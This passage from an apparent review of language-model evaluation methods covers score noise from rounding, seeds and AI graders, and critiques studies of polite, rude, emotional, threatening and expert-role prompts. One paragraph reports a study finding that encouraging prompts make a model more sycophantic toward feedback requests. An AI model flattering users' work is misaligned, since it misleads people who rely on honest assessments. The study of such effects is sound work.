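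Effects on single questions still matter to a user who needs the right answer every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 136 families of four closely related questions that people find easy, more than half of them about images. The five best models, led by GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five models averaged 86% on a stricter score, which is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each.

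Much of the drop comes from requiring 16 correct answers in a row. The five models averaged 96.9% on a single try. If their errors were random, they would get all 16 right only 60% of the time. If they always failed the same questions, and those questions were scattered randomly among the families, they would get all 16 right 88% of the time. The actual rate was 86%, which is close to 88%, so the best models mostly fail the same questions each time.

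The models rarely fail a whole family, though. For each of the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one of the four questions. This suggests that the errors depend more on the version of the question than on a missing skill. But the versions differ in more than wording, since some change names, layouts or the correct answer. Models also tended to fail the same version, so some versions may be harder. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed, which makes models look less reliable than they would on ordinary easy questions.

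The strict score also magnifies differences. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 pp on a single try and by 29.4 pp on the strict score. A trait that made one of the best models consistently fail another 1% of the questions could lower its strict score by nearly 4 pp.

### Software at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, a model's replies can change from run to run. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight tasks, with temperature zero and a fixed seed. Accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst runs. On 100 college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs for only half of the questions.

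Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) showed in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that the main cause is rounding. Models often use a 16-bit number format called BF16, which can represent 1 and 1.0078 but nothing in between. Suppose the computer adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, then 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 and 1 first, the result rounds down to 1, and after it adds 0.0027, the result rounds down to 1 again.

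The order of such additions depends on the type of graphics processor, how many processors share the work, and how many requests they handle together. On a shared server, the number of requests depends on what other customers are doing. Atil and colleagues could not inspect the servers they used, but when they ran Llama 3 8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, it gave identical results.

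A tiny rounding difference usually changes nothing, but it can change which token is most likely when two are almost tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, "have" had a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Once a different token is chosen, the rest of the reply may also differ. Long chains of reasoning have more points where this can happen.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which reasons at length, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.15 pp on the 30 competition mathematics problems of AIME'24 and 1.04 pp on the 500 problems of MATH500. The AIME'24 figure is about as much as the share of heads varies in 30 coin flips. For Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation was 1.71 pp on AIME'24 and 0.83 pp on MATH500.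 With 32-bit numbers, the standard deviations on both tests fell to between zero and 0.23 pp for all four models.

Repeating the runs averages out rounding differences if both conditions use the same setup. With activation steering, the steered model may need different code from an ordinary one, so the baseline should run through the steering code with the strength set to zero.

### Sampling seeds and training seeds

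A sampling seed fixes the random draws that produce an answer, so running a trained model with different seeds shows how much its score varies by chance. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters with 20 sampling seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 pp, largest on AIME'24 and on another test of 40 problems. The 15 pp figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because chance variation on AIME'24's 30 questions can produce a standard deviation of at most 9.1 pp. In the paper's main results, the standard deviation is mostly between 3 and 8 pp on AIME'24 and usually below 2 pp on MATH500.

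Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published improvements, averaging ten runs on AIME'24. The Open-RS models, produced by further training of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, had reportedly gained 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. In the retest, the original model scored 28.7% and the three Open-RS versions scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%. The largest gain, 2.6 pp, is less than one standard error, even ignoring question noise. DeepScaleR, another version of the original model, scored 37.0%, a gain of about three standard errors, and also improved on the following year's problems.

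Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Larger tests need fewer runs. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2, five times in each condition. The standard deviations between runs were only 0.10 to 0.58 percentage points.

A training seed fixes random choices made during training, such as the starting weights or the order of the examples. Changing it produces a different model, which can score differently even if both models answer every question a thousand times. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed for the starting weights.

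| Test | Questions | Average score | Standard deviation between training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (commonsense) | 10,042 | 70.1% | 0.21 pp |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 1,319 | 4.1% | 0.41 pp |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 1,165 | 39.7% | 0.80 pp |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9% | 1.11 pp |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8% | 2.15 pp |

These figures are small, but the models were weak by today's standards. The GSM8K figure comes from models that could hardly do arithmetic, so it is a poor guide to how much a capable model would vary.

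Results can vary much more when a finished model is trained further. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports three runs of the same recipe for training a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. The scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 pp. No change to the data or recipe had an effect that large. The model from the weakest run left out the requested answer line in 41% of its replies, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, so much of its low score may come from formatting. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, but they show that a single run can be misleading.

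A study of prompts needs several sampled answers and several wordings, but no new training runs. The same is true of activation steering. Researchers usually calculate the steering direction from a sample of texts, and another sample would give a slightly different direction, so they should also repeat the calculation with other texts.

A study that trains a trait into a model needs to repeat both the training and the testing. If training runs have a standard deviation of 1 pp, the difference between one trait-trained model and one control has a standard deviation of 1.4 pp from training alone. More test questions or sampled answers cannot reduce that, but averaging five training runs in each condition would reduce it to 0.6 pp. Liu and colleagues trained each model only once per trait, so the training seed alone could explain most of the small changes they measured.

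### Graders

A program can check a number against an answer key, but grading essays, advice or safety takes judgement. Researchers often use another language model as the grader, and its grades can depend on what it sees besides the answer. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that answer questions about Korean policy reports, graded from 0 to 2. The more elaborate system led on correctness by 0.060 when the grader also saw a record of its working, and trailed by 0.010 when the grader saw only the answers. The regrading changed some other details too, and the 95% interval for the first figure ran from −0.080 to +0.200. Neither result shows which system was more often correct, but grading only once would not have shown how easily the order could change.

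Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, combines these sources of variation in a framework called total evaluation error. Suppose a study uses N questions, V wordings, M graders and R repeats of each combination. Leaving out the terms for temperature, the variance of the average score is:

variance = questions/N + wordings/V + graders/M + (questions × wordings)/(N·V) + (questions × graders)/(N·M) + (wordings × graders)/(V·M) + unexplained/(N·V·M) + answer noise/(N·V·M·R)

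Each name stands for a variance. The terms with a multiplication sign are interactions. For example, "questions × graders" is the variance from graders disagreeing about particular questions. A small pilot study with several wordings and graders is enough to estimate the terms, and the formula then predicts the error of a larger study.

Increasing the number of questions, N, does not reduce the error from the choice of wording or grader. A study with one wording and one grader has all of that error, however many questions it asks. The usual standard error leaves it out, because results from one wording and one grader can't show how much results vary across wordings or graders.

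Messing demonstrated the problem on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot replies is better. Messing used language models as graders and compared the results from single combinations of grader and wording with the average over three graders and five wordings. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% intervals for a single combination contained that average only 78% of the time. Adding matches lowered this percentage, because the intervals narrowed around the result of that one combination.

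In Messing's application to safety ratings, three language models judged 141 replies from Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and two other models. Differences between graders, including their interactions with questions and wordings, accounted for 73% of the variance, and wording alone for less than 0.5%. In this application and another on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the full error was roughly two to three times as large. The full error is appropriate for claims meant to hold for other graders too, but if only the chosen graders matter, Messing's intervals are wider than necessary.

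For the safety ratings, Messing estimates that using three wordings and three graders instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Adding two more wordings and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the cost of using one wording and one grader.

Wording affects scores much less on tests with an answer key. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, Messing found that wording accounted for only 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing excluded a fifth wording, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter. The software cut off many replies to that wording before they reached an answer, and counting those replies as wrong would have raised wording's share of the variance to 70%.

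As with faults in answer extraction, a grader's general strictness cancels out when a study compares a trait with a baseline, but a tendency to score friendly writing higher does not, because the trait may change how friendly the answers are. Adding questions will not remove this bias, and adding graders will help only if their preferences differ.

### Trait effects against neutral rewordings

The *Brittlebench* results allow a rough comparison of trait prompts with rewordings that carry no trait. Romanou and colleagues added a persona or an emotional phrase to some prompts, paraphrased others, and padded others with quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at both ends. The table gives the changes from the baseline in percentage points, averaged over the six tests.

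| Model | Persona | Emotional phrase | Three paraphrases | Three kinds of padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.96 | −0.59 | −0.38 to +0.07 | −1.87 to +1.46 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | −4.01 | −4.07 | −5.66 to −4.55 | −0.77 to +0.83 |
| Qwen3 32B | −0.35 | −0.83 | −0.49 to −0.23 | −5.41 to −1.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.05 | −0.01 | −0.60 to −0.20 | −16.47 to +0.04 |
| Qwen3 4B | −0.79 | −0.67 | −1.18 to −0.04 | −7.17 to +0.43 |
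| Llama 3.3 70B | −1.04 | −1.37 | −0.88 to −0.58 | −6.65 to +0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −5.31 | −2.11 | +1.92 to +2.37 | −10.51 to −6.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.78 | −2.53 | +1.78 to +3.23 | −21.61 to −3.29 |

For every model, the changes from the persona and the emotional phrase lie within the range of the six neutral changes. Strings of quotation marks widen that range, though, so the paraphrases are a fairer comparison. GPT-5 lost about 4 percentage points with either the persona or the emotional phrase, but it lost more with each paraphrase, so neither loss is good evidence of a trait effect.

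The persona lowered the scores of the two Llama 3.1 models by 5.31 and 14.78 pp, while the paraphrases raised them. Adding an explanatory paraphrase to the prompt also raised both scores by about 2 pp, so extra text alone does not explain the drops. Unreadable answers might explain them, because with worked examples in the prompt, the 8B model scored only 16.16% with the persona, below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. For most of the other models, the persona and the emotional phrase changed scores by about 1 pp or less, and each effect comes from a single run.

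Scores under Messing's four MMLU wordings spanned 1.4 pp, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.7 pp, so two prompts chosen at random would typically differ by about 1.0 pp. The 1.5 pp gain in the "Be careful" example is not much larger than that, so wording could explain it even if the model got 15 more questions right and no new ones wrong. If the gain were instead the average difference between five ways of asking for care and five neutral additions, the error from wording would be about 0.4 pp, and a 1.5 pp gain would be hard to attribute to wording.

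## Polite, rude and emotional prompts

In July 2023, Li, Wang and colleagues tested EmotionPrompt, a method that adds a sentence of encouragement or pressure to the end of an ordinary task prompt (*Large Language Models Understand and Can Be Enhanced by Emotional Stimuli*). The best known of their 11 sentences is "This is very important to my career." Others include "You'd better be sure" and "Believe in your abilities and strive for excellence." The idea came from psychology, where encouragement and high stakes can change how well people perform. They reported relative gains of 8% on one group of tasks and 115% on another.

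### Where the 115% came from

Li and colleagues tested six models, from the small Flan-T5-Large to GPT-4, on two groups of tasks. The first, Instruction Induction, has 24 fairly simple tasks scored by accuracy. The second has 21 harder tasks from the BIG-Bench collection, scored on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is human expert performance. Human experts wrote some of the starting prompts, and APE, a program that writes prompts automatically, produced the others.

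The 115% is the average of two relative gains on BIG-Bench. The mean score rose from 10.16 to 11.92 (17%) with the human-written prompts and from 2.39 to 7.47 (213%) with the APE prompts. The second gain is about five points on a 100-point scale, and the percentage is large only because the models started so close to random guessing.

Both of the higher scores, and the scores behind the 8%, come from the best of the 11 sentences. Choosing the best sentence after seeing the results produces an apparent gain even if none of the sentences has any effect. The highest of 11 draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so if chance typically moves each score by 2 pp, the best sentence will seem to add about 3 pp.

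Averaged over all 11 sentences, the gain on Instruction Induction was 0.33 pp, from 51.65% to 51.98%. Three models improved and three got worse. Vicuna, an open chat model, gained 5.65 pp, while GPT-4 fell from 80.75% to 78.96%. When the prompt also contained five worked examples, all six models improved, by an average of 2.05 pp, which is the best evidence in the paper that the sentences help. Llama 2's gain is hard to interpret, though, because its baseline dropped from 33.46% to 5.08% when the examples were added. Something other than ability was probably holding down its score.

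Even a real gain might have little to do with emotion. One of the 11 sentences asks for a confidence score between 0 and 1. Another, which did best on BIG-Bench, combines several of the others and also asks the model to explain the main reasons for its answer. Asking for reasons can help a model simply by getting it to write out some working. Li and colleagues did not test neutral sentences of the same length.

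They also used TruthfulQA, 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. ChatGPT's share of truthful answers rose from 75% to an average of 80%, and its share of informative answers rose from 53% to 68%. Vicuna's truthful share rose from 77% to 82%, but its informative share fell from 32% to 5%. With one of the sentences, Vicuna's answers were 100% truthful and 0% informative. An answer that contains no information can't be false, so truthfulness alone is a poor measure of improvement here.

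For open-ended writing, 106 people rated pairs of GPT-4 answers to 30 questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The emotional prompts raised ratings for overall quality, truthfulness and responsibility by an average of 10.9%. Using many raters averages out their differences in taste, but the result still depends on only 60 answers, one pair per question.

Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tried to replicate the effect. They picked 750 questions from five reasoning tests, checked each by hand for errors, and gave them to six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. They added a randomly chosen EmotionPrompt sentence to each question, leaving out "Are you sure?" because models tend to reply to it instead of doing the task. Accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point, which was not significant (p = 0.74). The largest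 gain, 8.7 points for Llama 3 8B on 150 commonsense questions, was not significant either.

Vaugrante and colleagues appear to have used unpaired chi-squared tests, which are less sensitive than paired ones would have been, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that the effect is zero. But they also recalculated the original result without picking the best sentence, and got a relative gain of 2.58% across all the tasks instead of 8% and 115%. That is not far from what they found in their own experiment, so the two papers differ mainly in how they describe the effect.

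### Does rudeness help?

Ziqi Yin and colleagues reported in 2024 that impolite prompts often reduced performance, but very polite ones did not reliably improve it. GPT-4's scores showed little pattern across their eight levels of politeness. The rudest prompt (level 1) scored 76.47% and the most polite (level 8) scored 75.82%. The lowest score, 73.86%, came from level 3, and the highest, 79.09%, came from level 4.

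*Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, October 2025) reported that GPT-4o scored higher on ruder prompts, contrary to the usual advice to be polite. The researchers used ChatGPT's Deep Research feature to write 50 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, science and history, then put a polite or rude phrase before each one, or no phrase for the neutral version. A very polite version might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" GPT-4o answered every version ten times, and its average score rose steadily from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

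The finding soon reached the general press, including a story in Fortune by Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Being mean to ChatGPT can boost its accuracy*.

Dobariya and Kumar repeated the experiment in February 2026 and published the results in May, in a longer paper with the same main title, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026). The order had changed:

| GPT-4o, 50 questions | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude |
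|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 paper | 80.8% | 81.4% | 82.2% | 82.8% | 84.8% |
| February 2026 rerun | 82.2% | 81.8% | 80.4% | 80.6% | 82.6% |

In the rerun, the advantage of very rude prompts over very polite ones shrank from 4.0 to 0.4 percentage points. Dobariya and Kumar now attribute most of the differences to noise, except that very polite and very rude prompts both scored significantly higher than neutral ones (p = 0.023 and p = 0.011, respectively).

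That exception is hard to accept because the first experiment, which used the same test, model and questions, found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Its very polite prompts scored lower than the neutral ones (p = 0.0024).

### Two questions out of fifty

On a 50-question test, each question is worth 2 pp. The original 4 pp advantage for rudeness is therefore two questions.

Dobariya and Kumar compared the tones with a paired t-test over the ten runs. This test takes the difference in accuracy between two tones in each run and compares the average difference with its standard error. GPT-4o gives nearly the same answers each time, so the differences barely vary and the standard error is tiny. But all ten runs use the same 50 questions, so the test accounts only for variation in GPT-4o's answers to them. It can show that very rude prompts did better on these questions in that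 session, but not that they would do better on another 50.

Suppose two questions changed from wrong to right and the other 48 stayed the same. The paired standard error across questions is then 2.8 pp, so the 4 pp gain is 1.4 standard errors. McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.5, because two changes that were equally likely to go either way would go in the same direction half the time. If some questions had also changed from right to wrong, the same 4 pp gain would be weaker evidence.

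A difference of this size is quite likely to arise by chance. Meincke and colleagues found that the choice between "Please" and "I order" can strongly raise or lower a model's performance on a single question, so a small set can easily contain one or two more questions where rudeness helps than where politeness does.

The choice of questions doesn't explain why the rerun differed, since both sessions used the same ones. The model behind the service may have changed between the two sessions, or the servers may have handled the requests differently. Ten runs in one session can't measure either kind of variation.

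The 2026 paper also has results for three other models on the 50 questions. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, scored at least 99.2% with every tone, so it had almost no room to improve. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 97.2% and 99.2%. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the widest range, from 84% with neutral prompts to 92% with very rude ones. That is a difference of four questions. Even if no other answers changed, the exact p-value would be 12.5%.

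### Threats and flattery on 570 questions

For a larger test, Dobariya and Kumar took ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. They also added flattery ("You are the greatest of inventions humans have ever developed") and threats ("If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you"). The table gives average accuracy over ten runs, in per cent.

| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threatening |
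|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Threats raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 1.3 pp, with a published 95% interval from 0.7 to 1.9 pp. The standard error is about 0.26 pp and, like the earlier one, comes from ten runs on a fixed set of questions.

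The paper does not report the number of discordant questions, so the question-level estimate here assumes that 5% of the 570 questions are discordant. (Because scores are averaged over ten runs, the 5% is strictly the average squared change in a question's score.) The standard error is then √(0.05/570), or about 0.9 pp, more than three times the run-level figure. The gain is 1.4 standard errors, with a 95% interval from about −0.5 to +3.2 pp. The gain would be significant at the 5% level only if the discordant share were below about 2.6%.

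For a model that gets nine questions in ten right, 5% is probably not much too high. In a separate analysis of this model, Dobariya and Kumar found significant tone effects in 39 of the 57 subjects, with gaps of 18 to 23 percentage points between the best and worst tones in the most sensitive subjects. These figures are rough because each subject had only ten questions, and they cover all seven tones rather than one pair. Still, they suggest that a fair number of answers changed while the overall score hardly moved.

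All six tones, including flattery, politeness, rudeness and threats, beat the neutral prompt on this model. As with opposite personality traits, this suggests a cause other than the tone. The neutral prompt was the only one with no added text, so any extra sentence might have produced the gain.

GPT-5-nano's loss of 11.1 pp under threat, or 63 questions, is much too large to be question noise. Even if a quarter of all the questions were discordant, the standard error would be 2.0 pp and the loss more than five standard errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's answers were effectively identical across runs, which left no run-to-run variation to test, so Dobariya and Kumar used McNemar's test on the questions instead. After correction for multiple comparisons, the model did significantly worse with flattery (−10.4 pp), threats (−6.7 pp) and very rude prompts (−3.9 pp) than with neutral ones. Its small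 gains from polite and mildly rude prompts were not significant.

GPT-4o's loss of 2.1 percentage points under threat is borderline. It is 2.2 standard errors if the model gets 5% of the questions right under only one of the two prompts, and 1.6 if that share is 10%.

So threats clearly lowered two of the four scores, but the reason is unknown. Dobariya and Kumar suggest that different tones put a model into different modes of reasoning. On this account, a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash reason harder, while GPT-5-nano directs its effort to safety checks. They call the details speculative, and their only direct evidence is that response times for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite varied by up to 40% between tones. A simpler possibility is that GPT-5-nano sometimes refused to answer, or replied to the threat in words that the software could not read as a letter. The paper gives no count of such replies.

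The design limits the conclusions in two more ways. First, every prompt told the model to reply with a single letter and "Do not explain", so a model such as GPT-4o, which does not reason privately before replying, has to answer without any working. The effect may be different or absent when the model can write out its reasoning. Second, the paper lists at most three phrasings for each tone. One of the threats calls the model "the worst of all scumbags", and another tells it that it will probably not exist tomorrow. Different threats could have different effects, and three sentences represent the range of possible threats much less well than the 570 questions represent MMLU.

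An amateur experiment with six open models, described in the post *Prompt framing changes LLM performance and safety*, found no clear effect from the threat "Do this now, or I'm ending this session for good." Relative to the baseline, the typical score fell by 1.2% on hard science questions (standard error 8.6%) and 1.6% on TruthfulQA (4.0%), and rose by 2.6% on a programming test (2.8%). Each change was smaller than its stated standard error. Flattery's best result, a 3.6% gain in programming, was also too small to distinguish from noise.

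### Three more models, tested question by question

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) used a better analysis before the 2026 rerun came out. They gave 1,446 MMLU questions from six subjects to GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta. They averaged ten answers per tone for each question and made paired comparisons across questions, so their intervals reflect variation across questions as well as across repeated answers.

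Of 54 comparisons between two tones on a single subject, four were significant at the 5% level. About 2.7 would be significant by chance alone, and Cai and colleagues did not correct for this. Three of the four were in philosophy. GPT-4o mini scored 3.1 pp lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones, but it also scored 2.1 pp lower with very polite prompts.

Most of the small differences went against rudeness. Of the 36 comparisons that included very rude prompts, the neutral or polite version did better in 27, the rude one did better in five, and four were ties. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because each rude result appears in two comparisons.

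The strongest evidence for an effect in Cai and colleagues' paper comes from Llama 4 Scout's combined results, although they conclude that the effects fade when subjects are combined. Across the three humanities subjects, the model scored 1.94 percentage points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones (interval 0.74 to 3.14). The difference is about 3.2 standard errors and remains significant after correcting for all 18 combined comparisons. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher with very rude prompts in the same subjects, but not significantly.

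The wording is again the weak point, because the example prompts use only one sentence for each tone, the polite one and the "poor creature" one from Dobariya and Kumar. Llama 4 Scout probably does get a few more humanities questions wrong after that insult, but this doesn't show that rudeness in general has the same effect.

### Emotion in the user's voice

Zhao and colleagues tested prompts closer to what an angry or panicked user might type to a chatbot. The sentences they added expressed the user's own happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise, rather than urging the model to do well. GPT-4o wrote a new sentence of five to eight words for each question, such as "I'm seriously freaking out about this decision!" before a question about saving money for a holiday.

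The main experiment covered Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 on six tests: arithmetic, hard general reasoning, medicine, reading comprehension, everyday science, and social situations. Most changes were close to zero. On GSM8K, the arithmetic test, DeepSeek scored 94.97% at baseline and between 94.62% and 95.42% with the six emotions. Qwen3 14B scored 93.93% at baseline and between 93.74% and 94.15% with the emotions.

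A fourth model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS, appears only in an additional test on GSM8K, where its scores were less stable. They fell with five of the six emotions, and the largest drop was 1.8 pp, with anger. If 5% of the 1,319 answers switched between right and wrong, that drop would be nearly three standard errors, so it may be real. The drop shrank to 0.9 pp when the angry sentence came after the question.

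The intensity of the emotion made little difference. On the medical test, Zhao and colleagues compared "I am afraid" with "I am very afraid" and "I am extremely afraid", and did the same for the other emotions. Some scores fell slightly as the wording grew stronger, while others stayed flat or recovered. Even the strongest wording is fairly tame, so the result doesn't rule out a larger effect from a long, desperate message.

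Zhao and colleagues also checked whether it mattered that a language model had written the sentences. Four graduate students wrote their own versions for a sample of medical questions, 219 of which had usable answers. Qwen3 14B scored about the same with both sets. The students' sentences were often milder. For one question, a student wrote "I'm surprised by the complexity of this medical case", while GPT-4o wrote "Wait, are you seriously telling me this just happened?!" With 219 questions, however, the comparison could detect only a large difference. Even if the model answered just 5% of questions correctly with one set and incorrectly with the other, the smallest detectable difference in accuracy would be 4.2 percentage points.

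Scores varied most on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. The same emotion could raise one model's score and lower another's. Zhao and colleagues think that emotional text interferes more with questions about feelings, which is plausible. But social questions also tend to have two defensible answers, and a model that rates them almost equally may switch after any added sentence. The experiment didn't test a neutral added sentence, so it can't separate the two explanations. It also used ordinary released models, so it doesn't settle how a model trained to be warm responds to an upset user.

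### Choosing an emotion for each question

No single emotion helped consistently, but different questions might benefit from different emotions. Zhao and colleagues built a system called EmotionRL to exploit this. For each training question, they ran the model with each of the six emotions and recorded which ones led to a correct answer. They then trained a small network to predict the useful emotions from the question's text. When a new question arrives, the network picks an emotion, and the model answers once with the sentence for that emotion added.

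On five tests, EmotionRL did at least as well as the average of the six fixed emotions, and often better. Its scores come from questions the network did not see in training, which avoids EmotionPrompt's mistake of choosing the best prompt on the same questions used to report the gain.

The average of six emotions is an easy standard to beat. If happiness does slightly better than the others overall, a system that always picks happiness will beat the average without adapting to individual questions. The training method could produce such a system. It gives an emotion that succeeds on a question about 2.7 times the weight of one that fails. When all six succeed or all six fail, they get equal weight and the network learns nothing from that question. Most questions on an easy test are like this, so the network may learn little beyond which emotion is best on average.

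A fair test would compare EmotionRL with the best single emotion, chosen in advance from the training questions. Another would train the same kind of network to choose among six neutral sentences. If that worked just as well, the benefit would come from having several prompts to choose from rather than from emotion. EmotionRL also has to add an emotion every time, even when the plain question would work best. Zhao and colleagues compared it with plain questions and found modest gains, but without the other two comparisons, those gains can't be credited to emotion.

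### A contrary result for joy and encouragement

Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about positive emotions in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*. They wrote 17 prompts expressing joy, encouragement, anger or insecurity, had GPT-4o mini generate 415 more, and added the prompts to factual questions for the same model. Joy and encouragement raised accuracy by 0.6% to 2.2% in relative terms, anger lowered it by 0.1%, and insecurity made almost no difference.

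The baselines varied more than the effects. Each of the eight groups of prompts had its own baseline without emotional text, and these ranged from 89% to 93%. The largest gain, from human-written encouragement, was 2 percentage points, from 91% to 93%, which matched the highest baseline.

The choice of baseline affects which emotion looks best. Among the generated prompts, anger had the highest accuracy of the four emotions, at 92.9%, and encouragement had the lowest, at 89.5%. Encouragement counts as an improvement only because its baseline was 89%, while anger's was 93%. Comparing each emotion with its own baseline is correct if the groups used different questions, but if they used the same ones, the baselines differ by chance and gains of a point or two mean very little. Patel and colleagues ran no significance tests and acknowledge that small differences may not be meaningful.

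They also report that positive emotions make the model more sycophantic, or too eager to please. They asked it for feedback on arguments, mathematical solutions and poems, with and without an emotional message, then had GPT-4o mini judge which reply was more positive. A score of 0.5 means no difference. Generated encouragement scored 0.73 on the mathematical solutions, and generated insecurity scored 0.22 on the poems. Human-written encouragement scored below 0.5 on both, so not all positive prompts have this effect. A positive reply may also be accurate, so a test of sycophancy would have to check whether the model praised work that was wrong.

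## Assigned roles, carefulness and confidence

Guides to writing prompts often recommend assigning the model a role, such as "You are an expert in physics." Like the emotional prompts, this sets the model's manner, but users hope it will also make the model as accurate as an expert. Other common prompts tell the model to be careful or confident. All of these instructions can change how an answer reads without making it more likely to be right.

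### Does playing an expert help?

Early results suggested that assigning a model a role changes how well it answers questions. Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, asked Vicuna-13B to answer MMLU questions as if it were a certain kind of person. It did best as an expert in the question's subject, and better as an expert in a related subject than in an unrelated one. They also tried neutral roles such as "student" and "average person" but never asked the questions without a role. The expert in the question's subject might therefore have outscored the unrelated expert only because the unrelated role lowered accuracy.

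A role can make a model perform worse. In another of their experiments, ChatGPT described 196 kinds of car in the voices of people of different ages, and an image-recognition program used the descriptions to identify photographs. The program was correct about 4% of the time with the "2-year-old" descriptions and 54.9% of the time with the "20-year-old" ones, even though the role didn't change what ChatGPT had learned about cars.

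Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, added the missing baseline of no role at all. They tested 162 roles on 2,410 MMLU questions with open models from four families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. No role scored significantly higher than the baseline. If the roles had no effect, about four of the 162 would be expected to pass the 5% threshold in the favourable direction by chance. This is therefore a clear negative result, although the comparisons share one baseline, so their errors tend to be correlated. Roles that matched the subject of the question scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than roles that didn't.

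Accuracy rose a lot when Zheng and colleagues picked the best of the 162 roles for each question after seeing the results, but that amounts to giving the model 162 attempts. When a program had to pick the role in advance, most methods did little better than a random choice, and on Qwen2.5 72B they did worse.

Roles have effects beyond those of rewording. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 roles with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models and five sets of questions. In every case, results varied more between roles than between paraphrases. However, Zheng and colleagues' results show that these effects are not reliably the ones users want.

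The best recent case for expert roles is *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on 27 tasks. A fixed role for each task, such as "an expert in biology", had no significant effect on average. Roles written for each question helped if they were specific enough, such as "an expert in Minoan civilization". Each step from a broad to a narrower speciality added about 0.8 percentage points.

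The specific roles may have helped by giving hints. Gemma 2 27B wrote them after reading the question, and it is larger than six of the nine models that received them. One role for a mathematics question mentioned the "properties of the ceiling function", which reveals the problem's topic. A matched control would give the same information without the role, for example "This question is about the ceiling function."

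Luz de Araujo and colleagues also gave the models irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour. These lowered accuracy on average, and by almost 30 percentage points for the worst combination of detail, task and model. "Your name is Victor" is a good control for "You are an expert" because it assigns an identity without any expertise.

### PRISM: lower accuracy and higher ratings

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, measured both accuracy and judged quality. They gave 12 roles to six open models, five of which had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Eight of the roles were experts. They wrote each role in versions of about 5 tokens ("You are a mathematician."), 75 tokens and 150 tokens.

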